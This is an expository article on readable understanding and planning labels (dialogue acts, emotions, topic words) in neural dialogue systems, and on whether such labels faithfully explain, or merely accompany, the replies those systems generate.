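# Explicit understanding and planning variables in dialogue systems, and whether they explain the replies

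## How understanding and planning variables are built into a conversational model

Neural conversational models learn to converse from large collections of human dialogue. Most generate a reply directly from the conversation, and people can interpret little of the computation in between. A few models produce short labels in plain words before they reply. Some labels describe what the user has just said, and others specify what the reply should do and what it should be about. Researchers who built such models for open-ended chat, from about 2018 onwards, wanted better replies. They also called their systems explainable because they held that a person could read the labels to learn why the model gave a particular reply.

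Understanding and planning variables are both intermediate variables, meaning readable labels or texts that a model produces between reading the conversation and writing its reply. Suppose a person types, "I finally got tickets for Saturday's concert, but I've caught a cold," and the system answers, "What bad luck. Will you still go to the concert?" Before answering, the system might label the line's function in the conversation (*inform*), its emotion (*sadness*) and its topic words (*tickets*, *concert* and *cold*). These labels are understanding variables. The system might then choose labels for the reply it is about to write: a statement followed by a question, sad at first and then neutral, with the topic words *luck* and *concert*. These are planning variables, and together they form the plan.

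The labels are appealing because the plan exists before the first word of the reply, and the part of the model that writes the reply receives the plan as input. An explanation that someone works out after reading the reply has neither property.

### How a neural model writes a reply

The labels are added to a mechanism that works without them. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) describes an early, simple version built at Google. The model is a recurrent neural network that reads the conversation one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) and updates its hidden state, a long list of numbers, at every step. It then generates the reply. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program takes a likely one, adds it to the reply and feeds it back in as the next input. The reply is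 complete when the network produces a token that marks the end.

Written out, the probability of a reply w₁ … wₙ to a conversation c is a product with one factor for each token:

p(w₁ … wₙ | c) = p(w₁ | c) · p(w₂ | c, w₁) · … · p(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Training uses the same product of probabilities. Researchers supply a conversation and the reply a human gave, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make each token of that reply more probable given the tokens before it. Vinyals and Le trained their model this way on data that included 62 million sentences of film subtitles, without writing any rules about conversation.

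The model could hold a simple conversation and answer questions that were not in its training data, but it could also contradict itself within two lines. It gave its job as lawyer, then as doctor when the tester rephrased the question. Vinyals and Le had expected such problems because people talk to exchange information over many turns, which is a different objective from predicting the next utterance.

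Later models replaced the recurrent network with the transformer, the architecture behind present-day language models, but kept the loop. The loop doesn't require the model to record that it is about to ask a question or drop the subject. If the reply is a question, the decision to ask it lies somewhere in the hidden numbers and only becomes readable in the reply itself. A planning variable is an attempt to make that decision earlier and label it.

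### What a dialogue act is

The name usually comes from a list of dialogue acts. A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking, informing or changing the subject. The idea comes from the philosophy of language, where J. L. Austin and later John Searle studied how people act by speaking. For example, a person can resign by saying "I resign." A guest who says the room is cold may be asking the host to shut the window, even though the sentence literally describes the temperature.

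Computational linguists turned this into fixed lists of labels that a person or a program could apply to every line of a transcript. The best-known list goes back to *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, by Stolcke, Ries and colleagues. In 1997, eight linguistics students labelled 1,155 telephone conversations between strangers by hand. The researchers had adapted DAMSL (Dialogue Act Markup in Several Layers), a general-purpose scheme for annotating dialogue, into about 50 basic tags that could be combined with markers for other features. The students used some 220 combinations. With so many, they didn't agree well enough, and a statistical model had too few examples of each to learn from, so the researchers merged the combinations into 42 mutually exclusive acts.

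In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the other is at college (a yes-no question). The other says "Yeah" (a yes-answer) and adds that it is the last year (a statement), and the first speaker replies "Oh, good for you" (an appreciation). The 42 acts vary widely in frequency. Statements make up 36% of all utterances, backchannels such as "uh-huh" 19% and opinions 13%, while apologies and thanks each make up less than 0.1%. Stolcke and colleagues had modest aims for the labels, mainly better speech recognition, and described tagging as "not constituting dialogue understanding in any deep sense".

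A much coarser list comes from a collection of 13,118 everyday dialogues that Li, Su and colleagues (2017), in *DailyDialog*, gathered from websites where learners of English practise conversation. It has four classes:

- *Inform* covers all statements, and also questions by which the speaker really gives information (45.2% of utterances).
- *Questions* covers utterances by which the speaker wants to find something out (28.6%).
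- *Directives* covers requests, instructions and suggestions, and the acceptance or rejection of an offer (16.8%).
- *Commissive* covers offers, and the acceptance or rejection of a request or suggestion (9.4%).

With four classes, an opinion about a band and the year the band formed get the same label. The labels still capture regular sequences in conversation. Questions tend to be followed by an *inform*, and directives by a *commissive*. This helps with planning because the next act is partly predictable from the previous ones. Li and colleagues also found that in 18.3% of the dialogues, somebody answers a question and then asks one in the same turn. A system that allows only one act per turn cannot plan such a reply.

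### Understanding, planning and wording as separate steps

Engineers used labels of this kind long before neural networks wrote replies. *Dialogue Systems Engineering* (Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2025) describes the widely used architecture as a pipeline. One module analyses the user's words, another tracks the state of the dialogue, a third selects an action, and a fourth puts the action into words. In a restaurant-booking system, the first two might record "Friday, four people", the third might select "ask for the time", and the fourth would produce "What time would you like?"

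Nakano and colleagues note that each module in this arrangement works largely on its own and passes little to its neighbours, so developers can replace one without changing the others. This isolation also makes the labels informative. Because a wording module that receives only "ask for the time" has little other information to use, anyone who reads the label knows most of what shaped the sentence.

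Isolating the modules also has a drawback. If the first module records Thursday instead of Friday, every later module works from the wrong day. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?*, a 2025 paper on customer-service assistants, describes how such cascading errors were a persistent problem in pipeline systems and were hard to correct without human intervention. It also describes how designers moved towards end-to-end models, which learn to map the dialogue history directly to a response.

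*A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues, 2020) compromises between the two designs by keeping the steps of the pipeline but having a single language model write them all in sequence as one text. The model reads the conversation and lists what the user wants, with each entry made up of a domain, a slot and a value. A database look-up adds the number of matching entries. The model then writes the actions it will take, and then the response. Its input at every step includes all the preceding text, including the conversation. The approach beat earlier end-to-end results on a standard collection of task dialogues, with a gain of 9.7 percentage points in how often the system supplied everything the user had asked for.

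This layout reduces cascading errors, since a model that has recorded the wrong day can still find the right one in the user's own words when it writes the response. It also means the response can draw on the conversation directly, whatever the labels contain.

Task-oriented systems also have the advantage that the task supplies the labels. A booking, for example, has a day, a time and a number of guests. Open-ended chat has no slots to fill, so anyone who wanted to plan it had to find labels that apply to conversation on any topic.

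### One dialogue act for each reply (2018)

Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, chose labels by considering what keeps people chatting. Chat models of the time often gave replies such as "I see" or "I think so", which fit almost anything and don't move the conversation forward. Xu, Wu and Wu merged many of the DAMSL-based tags and added their own distinction between utterances that keep to the current context and utterances that switch to a new one. Combining that distinction with statement, question and answer gives six acts. A seventh, *others*, includes greetings, thanks and requests.

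The table below adapts their examples. The statements and questions follow a remark about plans to tour Tokyo in the summer, and the answers follow a question about when the trip will be. Three native speakers of Chinese labelled the utterances in 500 dialogues by hand, and the percentages are shares of those utterances. The remaining 1.1% were labelled *others*.

| | Statement | Question | Answer |
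|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the context | "Tokyo has lots of good places." (55.8%) | "Where will you stay?" (11.7%) | "This summer." (12.2%) |
| Switch the context | "I'm going to study English this summer." (12.4%) | "When does your vacation begin?" (4.8%) | "No idea, I need an A+ in maths first." (2.0%) |

The hand-labelled dialogues seemed to support the choice. About 78% of them contained at least one switch, and people stayed in one context for 3.39 turns on average. Over 85% of dialogues longer than ten turns contained a switch, compared with 47% of those shorter than five. Xu and colleagues concluded that switching is a common skill for keeping a conversation going. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a longer conversation has more chances for a switch, whatever keeps it going.

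Five hundred dialogues are far too few to train a model that writes replies. The team therefore trained a classifier on these hand-labelled dialogues and used it to assign an act to every utterance in nine million more from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum. The classifier made a fair number of mistakes.

The model consists of two separate networks, a planner and a generator. The planner, which the paper calls a policy network, takes the entire dialogue so far as input. One part condenses each utterance into a vector and then condenses the series of vectors into one. Another part does the same for the series of past acts. A small network combines the two results and outputs a probability for each of the seven acts, and the system chooses the most probable one.

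The generator is an ordinary network of the kind that turns one sequence of tokens into another. Its input is short: the chosen act, written as if it were a special word at the front, followed by the last two utterances of the dialogue. In the notation of the paper, with a for the act, u for utterances and r for the reply, the generator computes

p(rᵢ | aᵢ, uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₂)

Xu and colleagues cut the history to two utterances because networks of that generation struggled to produce sensible replies from a long history. As a side effect, anything said earlier can affect the reply only through the planner's choice of act or through traces in the last two utterances.

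In the concert example, the planner might select "keep the context, ask a question". The generator would receive that label, the line about the tickets and the cold, and the system's previous utterance. It might then write "Will you still go?" or "How did you get tickets?" The label fits both questions equally well, as it does every other question about concerts, colds or Saturdays. Whatever ties the reply to the concert has to come from the two utterances, because a choice among seven acts carries no subject matter. So even this narrow design has a bypass, a route by which the conversation affects the reply without going through the plan.

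To test whether dialogue acts improved replies, the team had each model write the final turn of 1,000 test dialogues. Three native speakers rated the replies without knowing which model had written them. A 2 meant relevant, natural and also informative or interesting; a 1 meant usable but thin; a 0 meant irrelevant, senseless or broken. The model with dialogue acts received a 2 in 24.4% of its ratings, compared with 18.0% for the best of the four baselines, a network that used unnamed hidden variables to vary its replies, and 4.4% for a plain sequence-to-sequence network. It received a 0 in 27.9% of its ratings, compared with 34.9% for the same best baseline. Its replies were also more varied, with a proportion of distinct word pairs about twice that of any baseline.

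The team then tuned the planner further by reinforcement learning to favour long and relevant conversations. This second version raised the share of top ratings to 0.273, but it also failed more often, with the share of zeros going back up to 0.341. Human testers talked to it for slightly longer, averaging 5.58 turns against 5.24 for the first version and 4.54 for a baseline that also used reinforcement learning. More switching seems to produce both more interesting replies and more replies that don't follow from the conversation.

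The claim that the acts explain the replies rests on examples. In one, two people fail to arrange a meal because one is at the office and the other is on vacation. The tuned model continues with "What are you going to do for your vacation?" under the label *switch the context, question*. The first version mentions being just back from Xiamen and wanting noodles, under *switch the context, statement*. Xu and colleagues comment that the acts "let us know why we have such responses". They say both versions are trying to move to new topics to keep the conversation alive. That purpose is the researchers' interpretation, since the labels record only that a reply switches context and whether it is a question or a statement.

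### Emotions, acts and topic words in one sequence (2021)

Three years later, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Enhanced Explainable Finetuning for Open-Domain Dialogues*, built a system with a much richer plan and no separate networks. In the meantime, pretrained language models had arrived. These are transformers that have already learned to continue text of all kinds and can be adapted to a task with further training, known as finetuning. The team finetuned two Chinese models of the GPT-2 type, each to write the understanding variables, the plan and the reply one after another, much as Hosseini-Asl and colleagues had done for bookings.

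Each utterance is labelled with emotions, dialogue acts and topic words. The eight emotion labels are fear, surprise, anger, disgust, like, happiness, sadness and none. The dialogue acts are the four classes of *DailyDialog*. Topic words are words in the utterance that also appear in a 6,000-word vocabulary. Because an utterance often does more than one thing, its emotions and acts are lists with one entry per sentence. In the paper's example, the reply "My favorite band is KC. What about you?" has the acts *inform* and then *question*.

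The training data, X-WEIBO, consist of 500,000 conversations of about five utterances each, taken from comment threads on the social platform Weibo. This was too much text to label by hand, so keyword software extracted the topic words and two classifiers assigned the acts and emotions, sometimes incorrectly.

The system rests on a factorisation, a way of splitting one large prediction into three smaller ones. For the first turn of a conversation, let

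- g stand for any background that is not part of the conversation, such as a description of the speaker's character,
- r₁ for the user's utterance,
- s₁ for the labels of that utterance (the understanding variables),
- s₂ for the labels of the reply to come (the plan), and
- r₂ for the reply.

The probability of everything the model must produce is then

p(s₁, s₂, r₂ | g, r₁) = U(s₁ | g, r₁) · P(s₂ | g, r₁, s₁) · G(r₂ | g, r₁, s₁, s₂)

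U is the understanding step, which predicts labels for the user's words (the understanding variables) from those words and the background. P is the planning step, which predicts labels for the reply (the plan) from the same material and the understanding variables. G is response generation, which produces the reply from all of that and the plan. In later turns, each factor also takes in all earlier utterances and labels. Training increases the sum of the logarithms of the three factors over all the turns in the data.

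This factorization is only the chain rule of probability, which holds for any three quantities in any order. U, P and G are the same network, with the same weights, applied at different places in the text. The order in which the network has to write makes the scheme a plan rather than a commentary.

A turn of the concert conversation would begin with the program inserting markers for the start of the conversation and the human speaker, followed by the line about the tickets and the cold. The program then inserts a marker for emotion, and the network generates *sadness* and a marker that closes the entry. After the marker for acts, the network generates *inform*, and after the marker for topic words, it generates *tickets*, *concert* and *cold*. These labels make up U. The program repeats the three markers for the system's own turn, and the network generates *sadness* and *none* for emotion,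 *inform* and *question* for acts, and *luck* and *concert* for topic words. These labels make up P. The network then generates the reply, "What bad luck. Will you still go to the concert?", token by token, conditioned on all the preceding text. When the person answers, the whole text, including the labels, becomes the start of the next turn.

Zheng and colleagues' program always takes the most probable token when generating the labels, so the same conversation yields the same plan every time. For the reply, it samples at random from the likely tokens, so one plan can lead to many wordings. The program also sets a minimum length for the list of topic words, which prevents an empty list, and blocks repetitions within it.

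During training, the network is given labels that the software extracted from the human reply, rather than writing its own plans, and it learns to produce that reply after them. The topic words are by definition words of the reply, so across half a million conversations, the words in the topic list appear again a few tokens later. This is why topic words in particular should have some influence on the reply.

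The third factor, G, is conditioned on r₁ as well as s₂. In later turns it receives the whole conversation history and all earlier labels, along with the plan. In a strict pipeline, this factor would be G(r₂ | s₂), and the conversation could affect the reply only through the plan. Here the history can also affect the reply directly, and G receives more of it than the two utterances used in the 2018 system. The designers had good reason to include the history, since a reply written from *sadness, none; inform, question; luck, concert* alone could just as well be about a singer who has lost her voice. But the formula doesn't fix how much the reply depends on the plan and how much on the history. Training determines this, and finding out requires experiments on the trained network.

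For 400 test conversations, Zheng and colleagues had three annotators score each reply on a three-point scale. They compared their system with the same GPT-2 model finetuned on the same conversations without labels, and with a version of that model that had to write replies of a minimum length. The annotators also scored the real human replies, which they believed were machine-made.

| | Relevance and coherence | Informativeness | Engagingness |
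|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without labels | 2.08 | 1.84 | 1.81 |
| The same, with a minimum length | 2.13 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| With understanding and planning variables | 2.20 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Human replies | 2.27 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

About half of the gain in informativeness comes from making the replies longer, and the other half comes from the labels. Once length was equal, the engagingness scores were 1.94 and 1.93, a difference well within chance. The team suggests that engagingness depends more on manner, which the plan does not affect, than on content.

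They also argue that the significant improvements "come solely from the modular framework", since model size and conversation data were the same throughout. That is nearly right, but the classifiers that produced the labels were trained on about 181,000 annotated sentences from other datasets, so the labelled model benefited indirectly from human judgements that the other models lacked. Better replies are also not evidence that the labels explain them, because writing down some relevant words first could help the network in ways that have nothing to do with a reader's understanding.

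Zheng and colleagues call the method explainable because, after an improper reply, "one can attribute the error by checking the predicted semantic variables". If the system had answered the concert line with congratulations, a developer could see whether it had mislabelled the line as happy, labelled it correctly but planned a cheerful reply, or planned sympathy but written something else. This practical claim about locating faults differs from Xu and colleagues' promise of a reason for the reply, and it could hold even where theirs fails.

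### Plans that a language model writes in words

Both systems are now outdated, as the first runs on recurrent networks and the second on a small ancestor of current language models. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies from 2020 to May 2024 on dialogue systems that offer emotional support, the branch of research where explicit plans have remained most common. Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly built specialised networks with explicit components for empathy and outside knowledge. Afterwards they increasingly turned to general-purpose conversational models. In current systems, a large language model usually produces the plan, often in whole sentences, either because it is prompted for one or because it was trained on examples that contain one.

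The old three-way division is still easy to recognise in the Korean counselling system that *PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The system prompts a language model separately for each step. A "state builder" searches the user's words for distorted patterns of thinking, sorts what it finds under six clinical headings, such as what set the problem off and what keeps it going, and infers what the user believes and wants. A planner then picks two speech acts from a list of eight, which includes *open question*, *complex reflection* and *affirm*, and gives a short written rationale. It expands each act into a goal, some points to cover and some hints on style, which a generator uses to draft the reply. Finally, a "critic", which neither of the older systems had, inspects the draft. It may keep, add, replace or remove the draft's question, so the question that reaches the user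 is not always the one that the original plan led to.

Other teams train one model to write both the reasoning and the reply in a single pass. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model with eight billion parameters to reason under four headings (context, cognition, emotion and support plan) before it writes the reply. The model learned the reasoning from examples written by four larger language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Its choice of strategies exactly matched the human supporter's in 29.7% of cases with the reasoning, up from 23.6% without it, and its wording was also closer to the human replies.

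Their format, unlike the earlier designs, alternates strategy labels with the sentences that go with them, because human supporters use two or more strategies in 17.7% of their turns, for instance reassurance and then a question. The opening passage of reasoning is a plan for the whole turn, but the second strategy label can also depend on the sentences already written.

The training examples for *EmoLLM* (2026) have a similar layout but different headings: the facts of the conversation, the user's needs and goals, an appraisal of the facts in light of those needs, the user's emotional state, and a response strategy, which the model may revise before it replies. Some examples contain only a reply.

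Short labels from a fixed list have not disappeared either. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, train a language model for emotional support, for persuading people to donate, and for haggling over prices. In each turn the model writes a strategy label k and then an utterance u, on the basis of an observation o that contains the dialogue so far and the facts of the task that the speaker may know:

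π(k, u | o) = π(k | o) · π(u | o, k)

This is the 2018 arrangement of planner and generator, but within one network. Ma and colleagues object to earlier systems that improved only the choice of label, because many different utterances can count as the same strategy. They therefore score the label and the wording separately during training. Their second factor includes o as well as k, so the wording can still depend on the conversation where the label does not determine it.

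## What it means for a label to explain a reply

A generator that receives both the conversation and the plan can write a reply that fits the plan without having used it. When the system answers the concert message with "What bad luck", the sympathy may come from the planned emotion *sadness* or from the words "but I've caught a cold" alone. The word "explainable" does not distinguish these cases, and people also use it for systems whose labels merely look sensible or whose labels a person can change.

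### Faithfulness, plausibility and controllability

A label such as *question*, printed beside a reply, only describes the reply. The explanation is the claim a reader builds from the label, that the system asked a question because its plan called for one. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* about a technique that turns a language model's internal states into English descriptions. A description can pick out the right state and still be wrong about what that state does. The researchers call an explanation faithful when the role it assigns to a state is the role the state plays in producing the output.

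**Faithfulness**, then, is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. It is a matter of degree, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give one way to put a number on it. Suppose that someone alters one variable inside a model and measures Δ, the resulting change in the score that the model assigns to a particular output. The explanation, consulted beforehand, predicts a change of Δ̂. The two agree if

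|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest error that the tester will accept. Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, add that training must have prepared the model for the altered state. Forcing the emotion *happiness* onto a reply to news of a funeral might create a combination that the network has never met, and the result would then reveal little about ordinary conversations.

**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers measure it by asking people, or by checking how closely the explanation resembles one a person would give.

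**Controllability** is how reliably a person can change the reply by setting the plan. To measure it, a tester sets a plan, lets the generator write, and counts how often the reply has the planned property. This count must be compared with a baseline. Statements made up 68% of the utterances in Xu and colleagues' hand-labelled dialogues, so a generator that ignored its label could still produce a statement most of the time when asked for one.

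Each property can be present without the other two. Šekrst and Geld recount a psychology experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Many participants didn't notice the swap and gave plausible reasons for a choice they had not made. Those reasons had no connection with their actual decision.

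Suppose a chat model asks a question whenever the user's message contains a comma. "It asked because of the comma" is a faithful explanation, and deleting the comma would confirm it. The explanation is only faithful, though, because few readers would believe it and the model has no plan that anyone could set.

A system can be controllable even if its labels are unconvincing and don't reflect how it produces replies. Imagine a system that prints a randomly chosen act beside every reply and never passes the act to the generator. When a person sets an act by hand, however, the program keeps generating replies until a classifier finds one of the right kind, so the person gets the desired act every time. Xu and colleagues describe control as engineers "picking responses from their desired acts", which would also describe this system, although theirs does pass the act to the generator.

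### Why human judgement cannot measure faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about natural language processing (NLP), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) objected that researchers often evaluated explanations without specifying whether they meant faithful or plausible ones. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge relies on reasons that the program never used. They thought this combination might be the worst.

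Human raters can judge how sensible an explanation looks, but they cannot judge whether it is faithful to the model's computation. Anyone who could tell that by inspection would already understand the computation and would not need the explanation. Gold labels, the answers people have supplied as correct, have a related problem. An explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and people's idea of the right reason is a poor guide to why a model gave a wrong answer.

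DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measure plausibility and faithfulness separately in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text collections in which people marked the passages that support each answer. They treat overlap between a model's highlighted passages and the human ones as evidence of plausibility only. To test faithfulness, they delete the passages the model highlighted and record how far its confidence falls.

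In dialogue research, comparing a model's plan with the gold plan shows whether the model plans as a person would. Zheng and colleagues report that their system agreed best with the human replies in emotions, acts and topics. This agreement is a fair measure of how human the replies are, but a generator that never used its plan could achieve it too.

An explanation can help people do a task even if it is false, so testing whether it helps doesn't show whether it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, but every explanation would be false because the highlights had nothing to do with how the system produced its output.

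Jacovi and Goldberg also object to all-or-nothing verdicts. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves out details that matter for some inputs. Critics can therefore nearly always find a counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, a plan could accurately indicate whether the reply asks a question but be a poor guide to its subject, or it could work only for short exchanges.

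Researchers have yet to agree on how to measure faithfulness. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason in writing, acknowledges that the term has no consensus definition. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

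### The case for models that are interpretable by design

Designers of dialogue systems with plans can appeal to a well-known argument by Rudin (2018). In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues against building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards if a model that people can understand directly would do. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. The imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong.

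Agreement in output isn't enough either. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data. An imitation of such a model could reproduce its predictions fairly well with a rule about race that the original never uses. That rule would summarize the predictions well but misdescribe how the model makes them.

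Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that understandable models are less accurate. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that needs more than 130 factors. Rudin expects such cases because limited data usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that people can read at least one of them.

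Rudin's argument extends to neural networks. She describes a network for identifying birds that compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities to decide the species, and the comparisons it displays are the same ones it uses in that calculation. Such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on.

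Madsen and colleagues have since carried the idea to a language model with eight billion parameters, Steerling-8B. Its score for any next token y is an exact sum,

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of a concept c and ρ(y) is the remainder that no concept accounts for. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The cost of the design did not grow with the size of the model.

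Jacovi and Goldberg answer Rudin by warning that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." For example, many researchers regarded attention weights, the numbers a network uses to weight the parts of its input, as inherently interpretable until several experiments cast doubt on this view.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines models in which one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text. The design guarantees that the classifier receives only the selected words. Even so, the selector could encode its own verdict in the words' positions, and the classifier could learn to use those positions and ignore the meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether this was possible, they trained a separate network to predict a model's verdict on film reviews from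 the positions alone. It was right 69% of the time for one model and 54% for another, against 50% by chance. They note that this does not prove the classifier used the positions.

Rudin's argument gives only limited support to a dialogue system with a plan. Her best examples can be checked by hand. Given a prisoner's age, sex and record, anyone can apply the three rules and arrive at the prediction. A reader can't work out "Will you still go to the concert?" from *inform, question; luck, concert* in the same way. The plan is readable, but the large network that takes it as input is as opaque as before, so the designers still have to show by experiment how the reply follows from the plan.

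### The designers' argument in five premises

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues set out their reasoning step by step. The former write that dialogue acts "provide interpretation to response generation", and the latter that a person can debug the system by checking its plans and control it by replacing them. Their claims seem to rest on the following premises:

1. **Meaning.** The label means what its name suggests. A reply with the planned act *question* is a question.
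2. **Dependence.** The reply depends on the label. If someone changed the label and kept the conversation fixed, the reply would change to match.
3. **Coverage.** Little else that matters reaches the reply.
4. **Choice.** People can understand why the planner chose that label.
5. **Use.** A person can do something with the label, such as finding a fault or deciding whether to trust a reply.

Control requires only meaning and dependence. Someone who sets the label to *question* gets a question if the label has its ordinary meaning and the generator responds to it. If *question* reliably made replies shorter instead, the reply would depend on the label, but people couldn't tell from the name what setting it would do. Coverage is unnecessary because the person asked only for a question and doesn't mind what else shapes the sentence. The planner's reasons are also irrelevant, since the person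 chose the label in its place.

A full explanation of why the system gave a reply needs the first four premises. In "Will you still go to the concert?", the plan explains the question and the word *concert*. But "still" makes sense only because the user has caught a cold, which the plan does not include, so "still" must have come from the conversation. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping a plan fixed and adjusting the generator to produce replies in another style, so they too expect some features of a reply to come from outside the plan.

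The premise about choice is more debatable, because every explanation stops somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes two positions on this. The philosopher Carl Craver regards the classic model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it includes channels that open and close without specifying the molecular machinery that moves them. Michael Strevens allows scientists to take such a part for granted and accepts the explanation within that framework, though someone could still deepen it. On Strevens's view, a plan can explain the wording of a reply even if the origin of the plan is unexplained. But a user who asks "Why did you say that to me?" is asking about the whole path from message to reply, and "because that was the plan" covers only the step from plan to reply.

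Madsen and colleagues list five conditions that overlap with these premises. Three make dependence precise: the variables must belong to the computation, their predicted effects must agree with the observed ones, and the test must stay within what training has prepared the model for. The other two require an accurate description of each variable (meaning) and a minimum share of the output that the variables account for (coverage). Their example of a variable named "sports" that might also carry hidden information about gender shows why meaning needs its own test. Changing the variable would have exactly the predicted effect on the output, but its name would still be incomplete. None of the five conditions concerns why a concept became active, so a model could satisfy them all and leave the planner's choice unexplained.

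### Two models with the same labels and the same replies

A thought experiment separates dependence from mere agreement. Take two models, A and B, with the same planner. For any conversation c, the planner always produces the same plan, P(c). Model A's generator writes its reply from the conversation and the plan s, as G(c, s). Model B's generator ignores the plan and writes H(c) from the conversation alone. Suppose that, for every conversation,

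H(c) = G(c, P(c))

The two models then produce the same labels and the same replies, however long the conversation runs. This is possible because the planner derives the plan from the conversation, and Model B's generator can use the same conversation to produce a sympathetic reply.

Readers would find both sets of labels equally plausible, and a developer who compared a million labels with their replies would find that both sets matched equally well. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a study of language models that write an intermediate structure before they decide, measures such a match as the share of cases in which the decision is the one the structure implies, but warns that a model can reach the same decision by a shortcut from the input. Only an intervention on the plan reveals the difference between the two models. If someone replaces the plan with another plan s′, Model A writes G(c,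 s′), while Model B still writes H(c). The explanation "The reply was sympathetic because the plan called for sympathy" is therefore true only of Model A.

A and B agree on every conversation but reason differently. This also counts against the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg found in many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

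*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps people predict the model's answers when the input changes slightly. Model B's labels are as faithful as Model A's by this definition, because an observer who sees the plan *sadness* can expect a sympathetic reply to a similar message. That may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the system's replies, but a developer who tries to fix one of Model B's replies by correcting its plan will get the same reply again.

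Interventions can also mislead. A generator might use any plan that fits the conversation but rely on the conversation alone when the two conflict. A tester who tried only conflicting plans would mistake it for Model B, even though it follows its plan in every ordinary exchange.

### A label before the reply and the same label after it

Suppose the planner chooses *question*, the generator writes "Will you still go?", and a classifier that receives only the finished reply also labels it *question*. This is realistic because classifiers supplied the training labels for dialogue acts in both systems built for open-ended chat. What does the planner's label add to the classifier's?

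As descriptions, the two labels are the same word, with the same plausibility. The classifier's label had no part in producing the reply, which already existed. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats an explanation Z that a model writes after its decision Y as a function

Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

where X is the prompt and U_Z stands for hidden factors such as the model's general tendencies. Nothing in this function forces Z to draw on whatever drove the decision. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that a model could pass every behavioural test of its explanations although the computation behind them never returned to the real cause.

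The earlier label is useful even if the generator ignores it, because it is a separate record. The researchers who swapped the faces knew that the participants' reasons were wrong because they had recorded the original choice. Similarly, if the planner chose *sadness* and the classifier finds *happiness* in the reply, a developer can see that the reply did not match the plan, which the classifier's label alone could not show. A program can also check the plan and stop the system before the user sees anything.

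Whether the earlier label helps cause the reply depends on the generator. A person can change the reply by changing the label in Model A but not in Model B, even though the label comes just as early in both.

Even when the reply depends on the label, the model may have made the real decision before generating the label. In their paper on highlighted text, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about Iran by a viewer who was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, so it settles on a negative verdict and passes only the word "disappointed" to the classifier, which returns "negative". The highlighted word determines the output but doesn't show that the selector chose a negative verdict because of "Iran". Similarly, a dialogue model that uses one network for planning and writing could have settled on congratulating the user before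 it generated the label *happiness*.

Jacovi and Goldberg addressed this by reversing the order. The model first decides from the full text. A selector then looks for a passage from which the model reaches the same decision, and the method presents that passage only as evidence for the earlier decision.

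## Explanations produced after the reply

Most conversational models have no planning labels, so anyone who wants to know why one gave a particular reply has to work backwards from the reply. Such an explanation is post-hoc, meaning that it is computed afterwards and played no part in producing the reply. The usual method is to alter the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. This needs no labelled data or retraining, so it works on almost any model that gives probabilities for its words.

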